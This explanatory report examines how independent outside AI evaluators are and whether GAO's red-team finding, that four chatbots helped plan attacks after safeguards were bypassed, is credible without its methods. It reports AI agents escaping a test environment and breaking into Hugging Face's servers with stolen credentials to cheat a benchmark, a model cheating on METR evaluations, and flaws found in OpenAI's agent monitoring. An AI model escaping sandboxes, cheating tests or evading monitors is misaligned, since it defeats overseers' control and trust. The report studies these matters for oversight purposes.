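Having outsiders recheck a random sample, as the Gujarat reform did, is cheaper than having them repeat everything. Re-checkers measured only a fifth of the readings, and the auditors didn't know which fifth. The Forum describes repeat tests that concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This is a sensible way to find errors, but unlike a random choice, it lets a developer guess which results nobody will look at. The broadband company could let outsiders pick 40 of its 200 benchmark questions and run them again, which would give it good reason to report all 200 honestly. This method wouldn't work for the red team's afternoon of testing.

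## How independent are today's outside evaluators?

Being outsiders did not make the Gujarat auditors honest. Judging an AI evaluator's independence therefore requires knowing who chose it, who pays it, what it can see, who decides what gets published, and what happens to people who speak up. Most of the public evidence comes from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

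### What can an evaluator see?

An outsider testing the broadband company's chatbot may have only the chat box on the website, like any customer. The company may also switch off the filter for her, let her inspect the model's internals (the numbers it computes while producing a reply), or let her read internal documents and talk to staff. She might test the chatbot for an afternoon without finding the leak about engineers' visits, but an engineer could tell her in two minutes that someone reported it in March.

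*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as being able only to send prompts and read the responses, even if the developer has removed the model's safeguards. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access adds the rest, including the ability to retrain the model. The paper counts information about the model and time to test it separately, and a developer can provide a lot of one and little of another.

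A tester who has only the public version of a model often can't tell whether the model can't do something dangerous or a filter stopped it, and usage limits may keep her from running enough tests. Deeper access also prevents false alarms, because she can re-run a worrying result and look for its cause. In June 2026, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a Californian nonprofit that tests AI agents, had deeper access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, including a "railfree" copy of the model, the model's unedited written reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR, 2026).

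Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

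An evaluator's conclusions should be no stronger than their access allows. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that link the two. At the first level, which they describe as the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's word, and examines the company as a whole. An auditor at the fourth level could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

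A first-level audit of the broadband company might support the claim that its chatbot leaked no addresses in a week of tests. The claim that the company handles leaks properly would need a second-level audit, and the claim that it hasn't hidden any would need a fourth-level one. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for every developer of the most capable models, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would presumably get more work if companies followed this advice.

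### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents were looking for information they needed for a task. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* adds that they were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

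OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, to investigate. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. The gaps may have been an innocent mistake, and OpenAI did fill them. But the investigators depended on OpenAI for the records and could ask only about gaps they noticed. An auditor at the highest assurance level would need a way to verify that the records were complete.

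The three investigators also had far too many transcripts to read themselves. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, quotes them as saying they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents with worse judgment than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. More days on site would have helped, but probably not enough, because nobody has a reliable way to read that much material.

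METR published the findings in late August, after OpenAI redacted non-public information. METR and Redwood said that they also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They stood by the findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also admitted that, while drafting, editing and redacting, they had weighed the risk that a developer would be less willing to invite outsiders in after the next serious incident.

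OpenAI didn't have to threaten anyone to produce that effect. The investigators wanted outside investigations to continue, which only developers could allow, and they weren't protecting a fee. Even an evaluator with excellent motives can therefore soften a report.

### Two researchers inside OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. They found several new weaknesses in the monitoring and in the limits on what the agents can do. Earlier in the year, one METR staff member had done a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic, according to METR's *Updates*.

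The two researchers had deep access. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could see internal code and documents and speak to some of the technical staff. They had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

Their right to publish was much weaker. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to reveal on their own whether it had. METR and Redwood had been allowed to disclose redactions in some earlier evaluations and said they expected more transparency in future ones.

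Evaluators who get deeper access can have less freedom to publish what they find. The two may be connected, because a company risks less by giving evaluators access if it controls what they can say afterwards.

OpenAI says it has since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. An outside evaluator who finds a weakness gives the public good evidence that it existed, but unless the evaluator also tests the fix, the public has only the company's word that it works.

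### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays?

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly. In it he promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise for his company, offering evaluators "employee-like access".

Six days later Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, and Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly.

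Accenture already had a partnership with Anthropic to get more firms using Anthropic's tools. It began in December 2025 and includes a joint business group. If Faculty found something seriously wrong with Claude, it would be criticising a product that another part of Accenture promotes. When NPR asked about this, Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, which don't mention the conflict.

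On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter about what would make an embedded evaluator "meaningfully independent". The number of signatories later passed 200. At a minimum, they wrote, no AI company should own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with AI companies, and no payment should depend on its findings. They also asked for broad access, control over findings and protection from retaliation.

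Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. Direct funding may not breach the letter's minimum conditions, which rule out payment that depends on the findings, because a flat fee might not depend on them. Anthropic itself says the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", but a pooled fund would do less good if Anthropic still picked who received it. The Gujarat reform paired its central fund with random assignment of auditors.

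METR shows how much an evaluator can raise without charging fees. According to its website, it is funded mainly by donations, takes no money from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. In the six months to August 2026, it raised commitments of about $71 million, which is a large amount for a nonprofit but far less than the sums in the Accenture deal.

But the companies do give METR heavy use of their models without charge, and access to models that nobody else can test. METR said in one report that this gives it a reason to keep relations "cordial". It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with AI company employees. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

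Ties to AI companies are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, who assessed nuclear safety before working on AI, told NPR that anyone with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies. That is a fair reason to hire such people, but it doesn't reduce their bias, so disclosing the ties matters.

METR can turn down a company's money, but it can't test an unreleased model unless the company gives it access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since March 2023. Twelve were partnerships with the developer, and the other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download.

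In every case described here, the developer chose the evaluator. According to NPR, no law required developers to use one, and the White House accord that AI companies signed in late September was voluntary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that a company can't shop around for the most accommodating auditor. They also want a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a developer.

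### Three dismissals

At the start of October, OpenAI fired safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak had been METR's main technical contact.

Korbak says OpenAI told him, without details or anything in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes the true reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.

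OpenAI says all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company also told *The Wall Street Journal* the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI did not say publicly what else it involved. The three had written to OpenAI's safety leadership urging the company to keep working with outside researchers, and OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations.

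An outsider can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true, since someone whose job is to talk to METR can still tell it something the rules forbid. But the effect on other employees hardly depends on who is right. An employee who hears that a colleague lost his job over conversations with an evaluator, but doesn't learn which conversation, will probably tell the next evaluator less. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). He is not a neutral witness, but it would be surprising if nobody felt that way.

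This matters more for embedded evaluators than for red teams that only have chat access. Much of the benefit of working on site is that staff can tell evaluators where to look.

### Who decides what gets published?

In his September essay, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were asking evaluators for strict control over publication. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened in some of the talks.

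Anthropic disputes that this describes all of its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it has already worked with control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new ones. New evaluators would therefore have the least freedom when the public knows least about them. OpenAI said it wanted only the right to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

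At least one earlier evaluation had stricter terms. METR stated in its summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol tests that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. METR also reported that it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. This is evidence that OpenAI did not use its approval to block every embarrassing result, but it doesn't show whether anything else was removed. A communications team also isn't an obvious choice for protecting trade secrets. METR had better terms for its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

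### The November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | How the scope is limited |
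|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up intended for 2027 |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training, to find and fix faults | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

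Apollo, METR and Transluce have access to much more than prompts and replies. Apollo's access includes unreleased models, copies saved during training, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. METR can sample saved copies of the model and records of its training, and can set its own priorities within the chosen run. Transluce can see selected models, OpenAI's alignment tests and results, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

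OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees Apollo can interview. If someone who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, it must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. For example, if three engineers said that OpenAI had skipped a test and no document proved it, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refused to confirm a statement, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

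Under the terms in Apollo's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the deal.

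That is an improvement on the summer, when METR and Redwood could not independently say whether OpenAI had removed anything. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise sets out the conditions its staff will work under, though Mowshowitz notes that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, by contrast, mainly helps OpenAI's researchers fix problems, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. This may well make the models safer, but it is closer to in-house testing than to an audit.

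### Short of an employee's access

The three dismissed researchers said OpenAI had retreated from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled that, shortly before he left, he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why any negotiation was needed when Altman had already promised employee-like access.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the staff's messaging service. She asked people to imagine being an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company business only with approved colleagues. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an evaluator's team.

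Mowshowitz makes what seems to me the more serious criticism: none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

Brundage and colleagues' second assurance level would require examining the company as a whole, but these agreements cover a training run, a set of tests and the behaviour of some models. Even if the reports found no problems, they would not show whether OpenAI follows its own policies.

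OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and follow a set process to get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Some critics welcomed the agreements as a first step. Nathan Calvin, who called METR's part extremely narrow, thought the collaborations were reasonable.

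One of the two main reasons AI companies give for such limits is to protect trade secrets. They fear that evaluators will pass what they learn to a rival, which an evaluator who works for several developers might do unintentionally. A person who knew of past dealings told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can be the same information a company considers valuable intellectual property.

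The other reason is security, because a criminal could use a copy of a model without safeguards or a list of the holes in a monitoring system. Evaluators have had security problems themselves. Attackers stole a METR access key for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests at two outside partners.

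These are good reasons for escorts, company devices and rooms that nothing may leave, all of which other industries use. Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably contain the risks. They are weaker reasons for limiting which employees an evaluator may interview, because the evaluator is already under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI can redact the report. Unlike redaction, which only withholds information from the public, restricting interviews can also hide problems from the evaluator. One advantage of the list, after October's dismissals, is that employees named on it know they may talk.

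Reuters reports that the companies also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but because the field is so small, it would also make each evaluator more dependent on a single company.

### Researchers with no contract

Some researchers avoid most of these problems by testing a company's product without asking for permission. The company doesn't choose them, pay them or edit their reports, but it can take away their access to the product.

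Suppose a customer, with her sister's consent, tests whether the broadband company's chatbot will reveal her sister's address. If the company's terms forbid any attempt to get another person's details, the company could close her account or threaten to sue, even though she means no harm and has found a leak it would want to fix.

AI researchers described the same problem in March 2024, in an open letter announced through the Knight First Amendment Institute. The terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often prohibited the kind of testing that finds flaws, according to 01net.it's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell'AI*. Companies could suspend a researcher's account, often with no formal way to appeal. That threat can deter people who need their accounts for other research, even if no company ever sues.

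ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* reports that more than 200 researchers signed an appeal to AI companies. They asked for a "safe harbor", a commitment to protect good-faith safety research from legal action and account bans. They also wanted a direct way to report flaws, so that they would not have to embarrass a company on social media to get its attention.

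Good faith is hard to tell from bad. A person who tries to get weapons advice from a chatbot sends much the same messages whether she plans to report the result or use it, and anyone the company catches can claim to be a researcher. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only people who follow established best practices, and would try to avoid shielding anyone from liability for real damage. That seems workable for people who register first or promptly report what they find. But somebody has to write the rules and decide who has followed them, and if the AI companies do that, they will again be choosing their evaluators.

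## Is a red-team report credible when its methods are withheld?

In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to get help planning attacks. They didn't tell the companies. All four chatbots eventually gave them usable information. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, describes the results but leaves out the prompts, the techniques and which chatbot produced each result. Nobody can repeat the test from what GAO published, so readers have to decide how much of the report to accept without checking.

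### Four chatbots, one test each

GAO picked these four platforms because Americans used them most. It wrote one scenario about a bombing meant to kill many people and another about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO assigned two platforms to each scenario at random. Random assignment protects GAO against the charge that it gave the more alarming scenario to a company it disliked, but it does little else because each platform was tested only once.

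Brinsa's *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026), a consultant's commentary on the report, adds details of the procedure. The investigators posed as people who knew little about AI. They began with ready-made prompts from published sources, which failed on all four platforms, and then improvised in response to the replies. They had decided in advance to end each test when the platform gave information that looked feasible, or after 24 working hours if it never did.

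Each test took less than 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point, but the investigators got around them using what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether a safeguard or an error was responsible.

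A chatbot that agrees to help may still give useless advice, so GAO checked the information through research, site visits and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander and a director at an association of electric companies. The experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attacks would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO did not test every instruction, and it changed some checks for safety reasons. It called the plans "largely viable", meaning that somebody could probably carry them out, but did not predict whether an attack would succeed.

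The plans contained some errors. IBTimes UK reports that one proposed date did not match any scheduled event, and only the platforms in the bombing scenario gave exact dates, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, said the two platforms in that scenario were "free of hallucinations", according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, which looks too strong. Readers can notice the discrepancy only because GAO published a table of results.

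### What the companies replied

GAO printed letters from all four companies. Anthropic wrote that it could not verify the findings, as CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* adds that the company asked for any further detail that would let it "reproduce the results" and perhaps strengthen its safeguards.

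Anthropic also objected that GAO had no baseline. Nobody had measured what the same investigators could have done without a chatbot, so the test did not measure uplift. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but was outside the scope of its work. It agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one moment, were too few for statistical significance, and could not support a ranking of the platforms.

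OpenAI asked where the details in the plans had come from. The question was fair because, according to MeriTalk, the investigators had assembled the plans from the chatbots' replies, outside sources and their own experience. GAO pointed to its description of its methods and said that ChatGPT had eventually provided information that could be used in an attack.

OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and counted three (0.9%) that fell short of its current policies. OpenAI and GAO could both be right. Many of the other 322 responses might have been harmless individually but useful together, or the investigators might have supplied most of what made the plan work. Only someone who reads the conversations can tell which explanation is correct.

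OpenAI then put the same requests to a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. It refused more of them, including the prompts that had produced the three bad responses. Those requests probably no longer work, but the investigators would have changed their approach after each new refusal, as they did in the spring.

Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it had improved its safeguards since the tests. It also said that its moderation policies vary by account, and that it considered GAO's paid American accounts lower risk than free or foreign ones. If so, someone with a free account might have faced stricter safeguards than the investigators did.

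### Which conclusions need the withheld material?

GAO drew several conclusions from these four tests, and they depend on the missing details to very different degrees.

| Conclusion | Would the withheld material help a reader check it? |
|---|---|
| Each platform gave information that could assist an attack | A little, but trust in GAO and its experts is enough |
| Each platform's safeguards reacted and still failed | A little, for the same reason |
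| Common techniques were enough | Yes, a reader would need the prompts |
| The platforms generated the plans | Yes, a reader would need the conversations |
| AI cut weeks or months of work to hours | No, because GAO did not time the work without AI |
| Misuse is a growing risk | No, because GAO tested at only one time |

The first conclusion does not depend on statistical significance, because a single success is enough to prove that a chatbot can help. Significance matters for a claim about how often such an attempt would succeed. With 95% confidence, one success in one test rules out only success rates below 5%. Four successes in four tests would rule out rates below 47% if the tests were independent and all four platforms were equally easy to beat. But the platforms surely differ, and the investigators may have learned from one test to the next.

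Knowing which platform each letter from A to D stands for would add less than a reader might expect. All four platforms failed, so the first conclusion applies to each of them whichever letter it was given. The names would show whether Claude or Gemini had helped with the bombing, but not which was safer, because nobody knows how either would have done in the other scenario.

The conclusions that stand without the withheld material are the least surprising ones. GAO had noted in an earlier briefing that researchers claimed to have bypassed a new system's safeguards a day after its release. Suppose a reader was already 95% sure that such a chatbot could be made to help. If GAO would wrongly report a success one time in 100, its report raises that to about 99.95%. The expert checks add more information, because most jailbreak tests stop once the model complies. GAO also tested the products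 as customers get them, with every safeguard on.

The claim about time would have been the most informative to readers, but it has the least support. GAO says the information was not new but that the platforms turned it into plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". GAO measured the hours but estimated the weeks and months. Publishing every prompt would not show how much time the platforms saved. To measure that, GAO would have needed a second group of investigators working with only a search engine, much as OpenAI gave biology quizzes to novices with and without ChatGPT Agent.

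### Reasons to believe it anyway

Suppose a consumer watchdog secretly tests a broadband company's chatbot, gets it to reveal a stranger's address, and announces this without explaining how. Customers who trust the watchdog now know that the chatbot can leak personal data, even though they haven't seen the prompts.

The watchdog's skill hardly matters either when it announces a leak. Suppose it would announce one 1% of the time when the chatbot isn't leaky, and customers can't tell whether its testers would find a real leak 10% of the time or 90%. The announcement is strong evidence in both cases, because it multiplies the odds that the chatbot is leaky by 10 or by 90. If the watchdog announces that it found nothing, its testers' skill matters a lot. That announcement would cut the odds to about a tenth of what they were if the testers are good, but would barely change them if the testers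 are poor. Readers therefore usually need to see the methods before they can trust a report of no failure, though a report of a failure can convince them without the methods.

Publishing the methods would also do harm, because attackers could use a working jailbreak without having to find one themselves, and perhaps use it on other companies' models too.

GAO may also want to reuse the test, and publishing the prompts would risk contaminating it. This reason for withholding them is weaker than it would be for a private benchmark, because the prompts went through the companies' own servers, and OpenAI must have had access to the conversations to count 325 responses.

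A public auditor also has a reputation to lose. *Investigative Operations*, GAO's 2007 account of its covert tests, describes how investigators used counterfeit documents to take radioactive material across both US land borders. GAO says such tests gave Congress "irrefutable evidence" of how well agencies cope with threats. Because Congress relies on this evidence, GAO has good reason not to invent a result, provided that somebody could catch it.

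The companies were in the best position to catch a false finding. They had good reason to deny GAO's findings and a chance to do so in print, but their replies don't deny them. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester could get harmful content out of an AI system. OpenAI admitted to three bad responses, which is hard to explain unless at least part of GAO's account of ChatGPT is true. GAO also conceded several of Anthropic's criticisms in its report, probably more than an auditor trying to mislead people would have conceded.

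### What an outsider can't check

The watchdog's announcement is much less useful to the broadband company's engineers. They search for the leak, find the one involving engineers' visits and close it, but can't tell whether it's the one the watchdog found. If the watchdog tests again next year and gets another address, nobody outside the watchdog will know whether the repair failed or the chatbot had two leaks all along.

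Anthropic was in a similar position when it asked GAO for more detail in October. A red team can withhold a method from the public and still share it with the company that has to fix the problem. GAO's investigators ended the covert tests described in *Investigative Operations* by briefing the tested organization on the results and, where necessary, suggesting remedies.

Readers also can't judge how hard the attack was. "Common" techniques might be ones that a novice could find in minutes, or ones that every security professional knows but few other people do. The investigators pretended to know little about AI, but they couldn't forget what they knew. GAO's figure of 12 hours therefore doesn't show how long other attackers would need, which anyone building a threat model has to estimate. One attacker might need a weekend, while another might need months or never succeed.

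Readers can't use the expert checks to answer OpenAI's question about where the details came from unless they know what the experts saw. Walsh told Cybernews that GAO had shown a bomb squad commander "the recipe", and the commander confirmed that it would detonate. If the investigators had corrected or completed the recipe first, the commander would have been confirming their work as well as the chatbot's, though there is no particular reason to think they did.

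Secrecy also makes cherry-picking harder to detect. If GAO had tried 20 scenarios and written up only two, the failures it reported would still be real, but readers would be wrong to infer that a typical attack plan takes less than 12 hours. The 24-hour limit and the random assignment make this kind of selection less likely, but readers have only GAO's word for both. GAO is probably trustworthy on this, but the same assurance would be less credible from a company that sells chatbot filters.

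A result is also easier to dismiss when nobody can examine it. In 2018 GAO reviewed the cybersecurity of American weapons still in development. Testers had broken into them with simple techniques, but the officials in charge "discounted some test results as unrealistic", CyberScoop reports. Someone who could study the methods might have shown that those officials were wrong. GAO also found that the Defense Department struggled to share lessons about vulnerabilities, which makes one weapons programme more likely to repeat another's mistakes.

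Even watching a demonstration does not always let people judge the risk. The House Homeland Security Committee has described one in which officials showed members of Congress how AI models answer dangerous questions. Some of the models had their ability to refuse switched off, and the officials concealed the models' names. One congressman said afterwards that models without safeguards "gave answers to all of those things", as would be expected of models that can't refuse. How easily an attacker could get the same models matters more to the risk, and the audience couldn't tell that without the names.

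Withholding methods protects a reassuring report from challenge at least as well as an alarming one. When GAO reports that a chatbot failed, the chatbot's maker has a motive to find mistakes in the test. That check is missing when a developer reports that its own secret red team found nothing, because the company best placed to object wrote the report.

### Locks, software and jailbreaks

People who test security have long argued about whether to disclose their methods. In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs picked some of the most respected locks in London, and people worried that discussing how he did it would help thieves. Charles Tomlinson answered in his 1853 treatise on locks that thieves already knew more than honest people could teach them, so open discussion mainly helped people buying locks.

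In software, researchers and vendors fought over whether to publish the details of security flaws. The US government's first national centre for reports of flaws, founded in 1988, told vendors about a flaw and generally kept quiet until there was a fix. Many researchers complained that vendors then took as long as they liked. From 1993 some of them published full details on a mailing list called Bugtraq, a practice known as full disclosure. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier defended the practice in a 2007 essay, arguing that vendors treat flaws as a public-relations problem, so the way to get flaws fixed is to make that problem worse.

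In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, criticised researchers for publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting software vulnerabilities, a practice he called "information anarchy". He argued that these instructions had served as blueprints for that year's computer worms, which damaged the systems of people who had no part in the debate over disclosure.

Later research supported both of them. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) found that when attackers had exploited flaws before the public knew of them, the number of attacks using those flaws rose by a factor of up to 100,000 after disclosure.

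Most of the field settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The researcher tells the vendor everything, and the details become public once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has used a 90-day deadline since 2014. A deadline gives the vendor time to protect its users while keeping pressure on it to act.

This compromise would suit AI in one respect, because a company that runs its own chatbot can change it for everyone in an afternoon, while a software vendor has to wait for millions of customers to install an update. Once the company has made the change, publishing the old jailbreak should do less damage to that product.

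In other respects, software disclosure practice fits AI models badly. A software patch normally removes a specific mistake, and the attack that used the mistake stops working. Jailbreaks are less tied to a single mistake, so training a model to refuse one may leave similar ones working. The same approach may also work on a rival's model, whose developer hasn't had 90 days to prepare. Developers can't recall models that people have already downloaded.

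GAO also withheld both its prompts and the attack plans, but a deadline for publication makes sense only for the prompts, which become much less dangerous as developers improve their safeguards. A working bomb design will be as dangerous in 2030 as in 2026, so GAO could reasonably withhold the plans permanently.

Advocates of full disclosure argued for it because vendors ignored private reports. GAO made its findings hard to ignore by naming all four companies and telling the public that their safeguards had failed. This created much of the pressure Schneier wanted without showing anyone how to carry out the attacks. But because GAO withheld its methods, outside researchers couldn't study the attacks and build better defences.

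### Keeping the whole report secret

GAO might not have published the research at all. Walsh told Cybernews that there had been "rigorous internal debate" about releasing it. Withholding a report is much worse than withholding a method, because people can't ask for details of a test they have never heard of.

In October 2024 a few dozen researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an organisation that specialises in testing AI. The participants found 139 new ways to make the systems leak personal data, produce misinformation or otherwise misbehave. NIST finished a report on the exercise but never published it, as WIRED revealed in *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety* (2025).

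WIRED's anonymous sources said the report was one of several AI documents that NIST didn't publish for fear of a clash with the incoming Trump administration. NIST did not comment, so that explanation rests on those sources alone. But the risk of helping attackers can't easily explain the decision either, since NIST could have removed the dangerous details and published the rest.

The main loss may have been the participants' findings about NIST's own guidance on AI risk, rather than the 139 failures. The participants had tried out the guidance and found some of its categories too loosely defined to be useful in practice. Companies using the same guidance could have learned from that without reading the prompts. The failures came from several different products, and the count alone doesn't show how serious any of them were.

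Selective publication also makes published clean reports less credible, as it would if the broadband company disclosed only some of the leaks it found. A reader who knew that some reports were missing could at least ask why.

The results of covert tests at American airports became public in 2015 only because somebody leaked them. Undercover investigators had got banned items past screeners almost every time. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the leak led to reforms and retraining. The public didn't need to know how the investigators had hidden the items, because the number of failures was enough to embarrass the screening agency into acting.

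### Scores without an explanation

AI developers publish far more about their tests than NIST did about its exercise, but they face a related criticism. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, examined the reports in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that their latest models were not too dangerous. His main complaint was that the companies published scores and a conclusion but rarely explained how the scores supported the conclusion.

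OpenAI's o3 matched or outperformed human experts on several biology tests, but OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Stein-Perlman pointed out that such scores seem to suggest danger, and that OpenAI had not explained why it thought otherwise or what score would have changed its mind. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human performance. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant.

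He also suspected that the companies were getting less out of their models than a determined user would, so that the scores understated what the models could do. Outsiders couldn't tell how large this effect was because the companies hadn't described their testing in enough detail.

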